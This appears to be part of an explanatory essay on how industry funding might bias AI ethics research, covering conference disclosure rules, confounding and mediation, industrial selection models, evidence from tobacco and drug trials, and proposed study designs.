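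| Funded papers that disclose | Critical share, disclosed papers | Critical share, papers filed as independent | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 points |
| 50, whatever their content | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50 of 150 (33%) | 13 points |
| All 20 critical papers and 30 others | 20 of 50 (40%) | 40 of 150 (27%) | −13 points |
| 50 uncritical papers | 0 of 50 (0%) | 60 of 150 (40%) | 40 points |

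The reported gap can shrink, double or change direction depending on which authors don't disclose their funding. If there were no true gap, omissions unrelated to a paper's content would leave the reported gap at zero on average, but omissions related to content could create one.

Either kind of selective disclosure is plausible. An author who criticises a funder has a good reason to mention the money, since it makes the criticism more convincing, while one who praises the funder's product might prefer not to. This would push the results towards the third row. But authors who evaluate a funder's product may find the connection hard to hide, while someone writing a critical essay on AI policy may think an old research grant is irrelevant. This would push the results towards the last row.

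Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared disclosure rates for different kinds of ties, but not for critical and uncritical papers. A researcher could fill this gap for AI ethics without searching for every author's funding. They could take random samples of critical and uncritical papers that report no company money, then check the authors' CVs to see how often each group omitted a tie. Similar rates would support using the simple formula. If the rates differed, the researcher could correct each group separately, although many CVs would be incomplete.

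### Disclosure rules at the main AI conferences

What authors disclose also depends on what conferences require. The NeurIPS *Funding Transparency Statement* requires authors with accepted papers to list all outside support for the work in the 36 months before submission, including grants, hardware, cloud computing and help with data or programming. They must separately list other financial relationships that could appear to have influenced the paper, such as part-time jobs, speaking fees and donated equipment, however small. They need not repeat a company already listed as their main employer. The wording is nearly the same as in 2020, and the 2026 handbook keeps these requirements.

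The NeurIPS rule would reveal much of the support that a search for grants misses, including the computing credits that AI companies give to academics. It would not cover a fellowship that ended four years before submission, though Abdalla and Abdalla would have counted that as a tie in their faculty study.

ICML's 2026 policy, *Peer-review Ethics*, requires authors to disclose financial conflicts earlier, when they submit a paper. It gives the example of company funding for work that evaluates or promotes the funder's product, which would cover the Pymetrics audit at FAccT. Only the programme chairs and the integrity chair see the disclosure, but they can share limited details with others if these matter for judging the paper, without revealing who wrote it. The published version must include a brief statement of relevant conflicts and sources of financial support.

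ICML's 2025 policy, *Publication Ethics*, already required authors to tell the chairs about conflicts of interest and to include them in the final paper. But it included no example involving a funder's product and no explanation of what the chairs could share with reviewers. The newer rule also deals better with anonymous review. Grant numbers may let reviewers guess who wrote a paper, so ICML tells authors to leave them out of submissions. AAAI also tells authors to omit funding acknowledgements from submissions to its 2027 conference.

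ICLR is less strict about what appears in the paper. Its 2027 author guidelines require a statement on the use of AI, but list sponsorship and conflicts of interest only as possible topics for an optional ethics statement. The conference's code of ethics does require researchers to consider competing interests, including those from their funding, and to report possible conflicts. The 2026 rules of ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference, include a similar general duty.

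In NLP, Bosten and Kleinberg found in early 2025 that ACL's code of ethics did not require authors to state conflicts of interest. They proposed adding a statement or a checkbox to the submission form. This would reveal little about the company employees they counted, whose papers already list their affiliations. It would be more useful for university researchers with company grants, consulting work or recent jobs, whom their study could not identify.

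Differences in disclosure rules affect counts of funding. A conference that requires funding statements will appear to have more company money than one that doesn't, even if companies fund both equally. The counts by Gnewuch and colleagues leave out NeurIPS, which has required detailed funding statements since 2020.

Disclosure rules also do little if nobody checks whether authors follow them. *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* all have disclosure policies, yet fewer than half of the company-linked articles in Bak-Coleman and colleagues' sample disclosed a tie. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026), Joseph Bak-Coleman wants journals to audit all the social media research they have published and correct articles that broke their rules. For an AI conference with thousands of papers, checking a few hundred at random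 each year would take much less work than auditing them all. It would also let researchers estimate how much company funding is missing from the acknowledgements.

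## What a correlation can show about bias

Even if authors disclosed every company tie and coders judged every paper correctly, readers would still have to work out what caused a difference between company-linked papers and the rest. Suppose 20% of company-linked papers criticise technology companies, compared with 50% of the others. This gap could have four main explanations, and more than one may be true.

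A correlation between company money and uncritical papers could arise in several ways. Companies may choose people who already agree with them (selection). Their money may change what researchers study or say (influence). They may stop or soften critical papers by their own staff, as Google's review of sensitive topics did (filtering). Or a third factor may lead to both the money and the uncritical papers (confounding). For example, computer scientists are probably more likely than philosophers to get company grants and, with or without a grant, to write about algorithms rather than power.

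One way to tell these apart is to ask what would happen if company grants and jobs disappeared:

| Explanation | What each researcher would write | What the literature would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The same as now | Fewer papers by researchers whom companies favour |
| Influence | More criticism | More criticism |
| Filtering | The same as now | Critical papers that companies now hold back |
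| Confounding | The same as now | The same as now |

Selection changes the literature without changing any researcher's views. A researcher may be right that a grant never affected their views, but grants could still have affected the field.

There is some reason to expect both selection and influence in AI research. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021), a study of company papers in that field, presumes that grants often go to people whose work already interests the company, and suggests that researchers may switch to topics that improve their chances of a company job.

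### When the gap disappears within each topic

In a hypothetical sample, 100 papers have company links and 100 do not. Most of the company-linked papers cover technical topics, such as new ways to measure fairness, while most of the others cover social questions, such as who should decide whether to use a system.

| Topic | Company-linked papers | Of these, critical | Unlinked papers | Of these, critical |
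|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Social | 20 | 12 (60%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| All | 100 | 20 (20%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

The gap is 30 percentage points overall but zero within each topic. A researcher who adjusts for topic will report that company links make no difference, and one who doesn't will report a large difference.

The right answer depends on why the papers cover the topics they do, which the table can't show. If the company-linked authors were writing technical papers before any company approached them, topic is a confounder. They would have written the same 20 critical papers without the money, so the adjusted figure of zero is the correct measure of the money's influence on what they wrote.

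But perhaps without the money they would have written 80 social papers and 20 technical ones, like everyone else. In that case the money moved 60 papers from social to technical subjects. Those 60 would have included 36 critical papers and now include only 6, so the literature has lost 30 critical papers because of the money. Topic is then a mediator, a variable through which the money has its effect, and adjusting for it hides the whole loss. That loss is the agenda effect that Abdalla and Abdalla were worried about.

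Adjusting for topic can even create a difference where none exists. Suppose 100 researchers with no company links write one paper each, 20 technical and 80 social, and 2 of the technical papers and 48 of the social papers are critical. Another 100 researchers would have written the same mix, but company grants persuade 16 of the uncritical social researchers to take up technical work. Nobody becomes more or less critical, so each group has 50 critical papers. But 48 of the funded group's 64 remaining social papers are critical, or 75%, compared with 60% in the unlinked group. Comparing only the social papers would wrongly suggest that company money makes researchers more critical.

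A safer method is to adjust for the topics researchers worked on before they had any company tie, since later money can't have changed those (although the hope of funding might have). This requires authors' earlier papers and the dates of their ties, which most studies of AI papers don't collect. Without that data, a study can still report the gap with and without adjusting for topic.

#### How strong a confounder must be

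A hidden factor can fully explain a large gap only if it is very unevenly distributed. Suppose criticism depends entirely on some trait of the author, so that a share *a* of authors with the trait write critical papers and a smaller share *b* of those without it. If the trait is present in a share *p* of one group and a smaller share *q* of the other, their critical shares are

*b* + *p*(*a* − *b*) and *b* + *q*(*a* − *b*).

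If a factor such as topic fully explains why one group of papers has a higher share of critical papers than another, the ratio of the two critical shares can't exceed *p*/*q*, where *p* and *q* are the shares of papers with that factor in the first and second groups. In the invented sample, the critical shares differ by a factor of 2.5. Topic can explain this because social papers are four times as common in the unlinked group, but a factor only twice as common could not fully explain it. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this argument in 1959 against the theory that a hidden trait explained the link between smoking and lung cancer. It applies equally to studies of funding, where a small difference between company and academic papers could be due to a factor only slightly more common in one group.

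### Industrial selection

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that when companies choose which researchers to support, they can lead a whole field to the wrong conclusion, even if those researchers are honest and competent.

Their example is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. An irregular heartbeat precedes most heart attacks, so the drugs seemed likely to prevent them. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this in 1979, warned that the drugs could make the problem worse and that most patients needed no treatment. The Harvard group judged the drugs by whether patients survived. Other cardiologists, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, a test that takes days or weeks instead of years and costs far less.

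Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker measure. With this money they published a great deal, then wrote textbooks and advised regulators. Eventually researchers without company money used the same measure. When researchers finally counted deaths in a large randomised trial, they found that the drugs greatly increased them. Estimates of the number of people killed range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

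Morganroth had recommended the same methods before working with the companies, so their money can't explain Morganroth's opinion. Winkle changed course after finding signs of deadly side effects, and the companies cancelled Winkle's contracts. The companies didn't need to persuade anyone, because they could pay for more of the research that suited them. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* aptly likens industry money to a megaphone for views that match the sponsor's.

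#### The model

Critics could still suspect that the money influenced these cardiologists without their noticing. Holman and Bruner therefore built a simulation in which it can't. Twenty researchers choose between giving a drug, which works 45% of the time, and withholding it, which works 50% of the time. Each round proceeds as follows:

1. Each researcher tests whichever option they currently think is better. At the start, each runs between 50 and 100 trials a round.
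2. They update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with.
3. With a probability of 2%, one researcher leaves. The newcomer starts with random beliefs but copies the methods of an existing researcher. The more trials a researcher runs, the more likely the newcomer is to copy that person.

Researchers measure success in different ways, so the drug looks better under some methods than others. For each researcher *i*, the model draws the drug's apparent success rate, *p*ᵢ, from a normal distribution with a mean of 45% and a standard deviation of σ. A company then funds anyone for whom

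*p*ᵢ > 45% + *T*,

where *T* is the company's threshold. Funding lets a researcher run *F* extra trials a round and changes nothing else.

Suppose σ and *T* are both three percentage points. About 16% of researchers, or roughly three of the twenty, will then have methods that produce results favorable enough to qualify for funding. If everyone starts with 75 trials, these three run 15% of the field's trials. With 100 extra trials each, they run 525 of 1,800, or 29%. Their share of the evidence has almost doubled, so newcomers are almost twice as likely to copy their methods. Newcomers who do so also qualify for funding, and the process repeats.

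Holman and Bruner found that the field became less likely to settle on the better option as methods became more varied, and that company funding lowered the chances further, with larger grants lowering them more. If everyone used the same methods, funding did not have this effect, because the company could not select researchers by method.

They also added a public funder. Rewarding the most productive researchers made matters worse, because the company's grantees looked the most productive and so received money from both funders. The field did much better when the public funder ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity.

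In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) object that no company could know in advance how often each researcher's methods would favour its drug. In their version, the company starts without this knowledge and learns from each round of results, but it still pushes the field towards the wrong answer. They also ask how a public funder could ignore company-funded work when researchers disclose their funding so unreliably. Their simulations suggest that giving out some research money at random would be a simpler remedy.

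#### Could this happen in AI ethics?

The model requires varied methods, rewards for productivity, and a funder that can choose among researchers. AI ethics appears to have all three. Some researchers test a hiring system by comparing pass rates, while others interview the people it rejected, and a company can easily tell which approach is likely to find a problem the company can fix. But the simulation shows only that industrial selection is possible, because Holman and Bruner chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any real field.

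If unfunded researchers adopt the methods that companies paid for, comparing papers with and without company ties could miss the influence of the money. The two groups of papers will look alike, as they did in cardiology. Finding no difference could therefore mean that the money had no effect or that its effect had reached everyone. The model predicts that methods favoured by companies will spread faster than others, mainly through the students of funded researchers. Historians of the field could check this, but it would be hard to show that the methods did not spread because they were better.

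### Evidence from tobacco and medicine

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews of much the same evidence and found that their conclusions correlated strongly with tobacco industry ties. Of the 31 reviews by authors with such ties, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

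After adjusting for a review's quality, topic and year, and whether it was peer reviewed, Barnes and Bero found that the odds of concluding that passive smoking was harmless were 88 times as high for authors with industry ties (95% confidence interval 16 to 477). The share of reviews reaching that conclusion was about seven times as high. The odds ratio is much larger because odds rise steeply as a share approaches 100%.

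By Cornfield's argument, a hidden factor could explain the whole gap only if it were at least seven times as common among the industry's authors as among the others. Most ordinary confounders, such as an author's age or speciality, are very unlikely to differ that much between the two groups. A prior belief that passive smoking is harmless could, because tobacco companies looked for scientists who held it. The study is therefore strong evidence that the industry's involvement mattered in some way, but it can't separate selection from influence. Filtering may also have contributed, because the industry suppressed research that did not support its position, according to the European Environment Agency.

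#### Drug and device studies

The differences in medicine are much smaller. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies reported that the product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

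The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results only 0.83 times as often as those of the other studies. Although this estimate comes from only six papers, it suggests that some of the bias enters when researchers describe their findings.

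Scientific American's *Many Antidepressant Studies Found Tainted by Pharma Company Influence* reports a similar pattern in reviews of antidepressant trials. Reviews with an author employed by the drug's maker were 22 times less likely than others to include a negative statement about the drug. Almost half of the reviews without such an author contained a caveat. Of all this medical evidence, these counts come closest to measuring critical stance.

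Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias the standard checks do not detect. But a modest confounder could produce a ratio as small as 1.27, and one obvious candidate is that companies may pay for trials of the drugs most likely to succeed.

#### The same drugs under different sponsors

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) dealt with this problem by comparing trials of exactly the same drugs. For example, Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor and paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, a rival company's drug. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

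Oostrom collected 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, all of them randomised and blinded. A drug counted as sponsored if its maker or marketer had paid for the trial, employed one of the authors or had some other recorded tie to the trial or its authors. The calculation for one pair, the antidepressant paroxetine and a placebo, is simple:

| Share of patients who responded | Paroxetine | Placebo | Difference |
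|---|---|---|---|
| Trials where paroxetine was sponsored | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Other trials | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The sponsorship effect for this pair is 16 − 2 = 14 points. Subtracting the placebo result matters because the patients in the sponsored trials responded better to everything. To combine all the pairs, Oostrom estimated

*y* = *α* + *β* × Sponsor + *γX* + *G* + *ε*,

where *y* is a drug's measured benefit relative to the placebo or the least effective drug in the comparison. "Sponsor" is 1 if the drug's own maker was involved and 0 otherwise, *X* covers the year and the rating scale, and *ε* is the remaining error. The key term is *G*, a separate constant for each drug in each pair. Because of it, *β* reflects only differences between trials of the same drug against the same alternative.

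Oostrom found that sponsorship made a drug look 0.17 standard deviations more effective. The average benefit was 0.35, so this was a 49% increase. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective drug in its trial. The effect was larger, at 0.25 standard deviations, when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials. This makes sense, since a rival company has a reason to make the same drug look worse in its own trial.

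Oostrom also confirmed that companies funded trials of more effective drugs and chose weaker drugs to compare them with. The simpler comparisons had not separated out these two factors, but the 0.17 remains after accounting for both.

Differences in dosage, trial length and type of patient explained little of the sponsorship effect. Selective publication seems to have mattered much more, because sponsored trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well. To estimate how much, Oostrom looked at 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and found results for only 23% of them. If the data include only one in four trials, and the missing trials resemble the few unpublished ones Oostrom could find, selective publication accounts for about 90% of the effect. Under a more cautious assumption, it accounts for about half.

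The effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to refuse trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Other rules on openness were changing in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

Suspicious patterns in drug trials can arise without misconduct. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani studied the unusually high number of significant results in companies' final-stage trials. Companies tend to continue with drugs that did well in earlier trials and drop the rest. This selection explained almost all of the excess for large companies, but only part of it for small ones.

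#### Research agendas

Agenda effects are harder to establish because they concern studies that nobody carried out. Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed the evidence across several industries in 2018 and found 36 relevant articles. According to the University of Sydney (2018), where Fabbri worked, 19 showed that industry tends to favour research on products and activities it can sell. Another seven used companies' internal documents, and ten relied on surveys or interviews with researchers. The designs differed too much for the results to be combined into a single effect size like Cochrane's.

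The 19 articles compared topics by sponsor at one point in time, so, like the invented sample, they cannot show whether companies changed the topics or chose researchers who already worked on them. The internal documents are better evidence of cause because they describe companies' plans to redirect whole fields, but they cover only the companies whose documents became public.

Fabbri and colleagues also examined projects sponsored by the food industry. Of these, 40% dealt with lack of exercise and 10% with highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. This imbalance suits the sponsors, but we can't tell how far they caused it without the same percentages for independently funded projects. Interviews have a different weakness, because researchers may not notice what influences their choice of subject, as *Whose shoulders is health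 research standing on* points out. That paper also cites earlier studies that disagree about whether industry distorts academic agendas.

### Why the medical designs do not transfer directly

Oostrom could compare sponsors because the antidepressant trials measured the same thing. Most used the same depression scale, and a patient counted as responding if the score fell by at least half. If the results of Wyeth's trials differ systematically from those of other sponsors' trials of the same two drugs, at least one set must be misleading.

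Studies of whether papers criticise companies have no such common outcome. If 20% of company-linked papers and 50% of other papers criticise companies, the right share might be 20%, 50% or something else, depending on what the companies did. Company-linked authors might be too lenient, or other authors might be too harsh, for instance because foundations or readers reward criticism. A correlation can show that the groups differ, but not which is biased.

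The passive smoking reviews that Barnes and Bero analyzed all addressed the same question, which had a factual answer, but two AI ethics papers rarely address the same question. A paper on measuring bias in loan decisions and another on police surveillance may differ in tone because their topics differ. Coders can control for topic, but this may hide any effect of industry ties on which topics researchers study.

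Filtering is also harder to measure in AI research. Medical researchers register their trials, so Oostrom could estimate how many were never published. AI researchers do not routinely register audits or ethics studies in advance, so nobody can count the unpublished ones.

Some AI studies do measure a common outcome. For example, two teams that test the same face recognition system on the same photographs should find nearly the same error rate. The drug trials are a good model for this kind of research, but it is only a small part of AI ethics.

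### Designs that could test AI research

#### The same researcher before and after company money

Comparing researchers with their own earlier work removes anything about them that stays constant, such as their training or political views. A comparison group without company money allows for changes that affect everyone. With invented figures, the calculation is:

| Share of papers that are critical | Before | After | Change |
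|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who receive company money | 40% | 25% | −15 points |
| Similar researchers who do not | 40% | 35% | −5 points |

The estimated effect is −15 − (−5) = −10 points. This estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the money. Coders should also read the papers without names, dates or funding statements, so that they can't guess which group a paper belongs to.

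Economists have already used this design to study AI researchers who take company jobs, though not to study criticism. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. After a permanent move from a university to industry, researchers wrote 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared people who joined six large technology firms with people who took tenure-track university posts. Five years later, those at the firms published 57% less than the academics, and the gap was larger outside AI (65%) than within it (46%).

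*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) finds that after researchers move to industry, their papers tend to become less novel and less influential. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) cites an earlier study of such moves, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021), as finding an initial rise in citations. Comparing papers from before and after a move can therefore measure changes in novelty and citations, and someone could also code the same papers for critical stance.

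Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who later joined the large firms were already publishing more, especially on AI, in the years before they moved. Some may have been trying to attract an offer. If researchers also tone down their criticism in the hope of a job, the papers they write before moving will already reflect that change. If the share of a researcher's papers that were critical fell from 40% to 25% two years before the move and then stayed there, there would be no change when the job began.

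The other difficulty is that researchers who move to companies publish few papers to compare. With a 65% drop, a researcher who would have published 20 papers publishes seven. If the seven are uncritical, the researcher may have changed their views, or the employer may have held back some of the other 13. This would be less of a problem in a study of university researchers with company grants, because they don't usually need a company's permission to publish.

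Even a perfect version of this design can't detect industrial selection. Morganroth's methods were the same before and after he was funded, so the estimated effect would have been zero even though the field reached wrong conclusions.

#### Applicants who narrowly missed a grant

Suppose a company's grant panel scores proposals out of 100 and funds those above 80. Applicants who scored 81 and 79 should be very similar, and luck probably decided which of them got funded. If applicants who narrowly won a grant go on to write less critical papers than those who narrowly missed one, the grant is the likely cause. A study would need about 90 people in each group, counting one paper per person, to detect a fall in the share of critical papers from 50% to 30%.

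Comparing winning and losing applicants is feasible for a large grant programme, but only if the company shares its scores and the names of rejected applicants. No published study appears to have had such data for AI ethics or safety grants. The comparison would also measure only the effect of receiving the money. If all applicants had already written their proposals to please the company, as Abdalla and Abdalla expect, the comparison would miss that influence because winners and losers would share it.

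The AI conference ICLR publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, which makes a public near-miss comparison possible. Miserocchi and colleagues followed about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, comparing accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar scores and careers. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a large technology firm by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. This is good evidence that companies select people by their published work, but it measures selection for ability, not opinion.

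Comparing the same accepted and rejected authors would be a poor way to find out whether company jobs make people less critical, because the effect would be too diluted. If a company job reduced the critical share of a person's papers by 20 percentage points, and acceptance moved an extra 5% of authors into such jobs, accepted authors as a group would be only one point less critical. Detecting that difference would take about 33,000 authors in each group if around 30% of papers were normally critical. Acceptance also affects careers in other ways. It helped female students get tenure-track posts, for example, so even a clear difference in later writing might have nothing to do with companies.

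A funding lottery would give a clearer answer than a correlation. If a company or a public body drew winners at random from all the proposals that met a certain standard, the winners and losers would initially differ only by chance. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto recommend random funding to counter industrial selection, but it would also be a good way to test how funding affects research.

#### One model, several evaluators

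The closest equivalent to Oostrom's study would compare evaluations of the same AI models by teams with different funding. Suppose teams funded by company A test its model and a rival's and find harmful answer rates of 5% and 9%, while independent teams find 7% and 8%. The rate for company A's model is four percentage points lower than the rival's in the evaluations the company funded and one point lower in the independent ones, a sponsorship effect of three points. As with paroxetine, subtracting the rival's result accounts for some teams being stricter with every model.

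Many teams would have to test the same versions with the same settings. Oostrom had hundreds of trials, collected over several decades, of drugs that did not change. Companies replace AI models so quickly that few versions receive more than a handful of independent evaluations.

Funded teams may also choose different tests from independent teams. If a company pays for tests of rude answers and avoids tests of dangerous medical advice, every result could be accurate and match what independent teams find on the same tests. A study that compared only results on the same test would find no bias, so it should also record which tests each group chose. If the teams registered their plans in advance, as drug researchers do, the study could count the planned evaluations that were never published.

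No published study appears to have used any of these designs to measure whether company money makes AI ethics or safety research less critical. The evaluation study may be the easiest to start, because it doesn't require a company's grant records or a judgement about how critical a paper should be.
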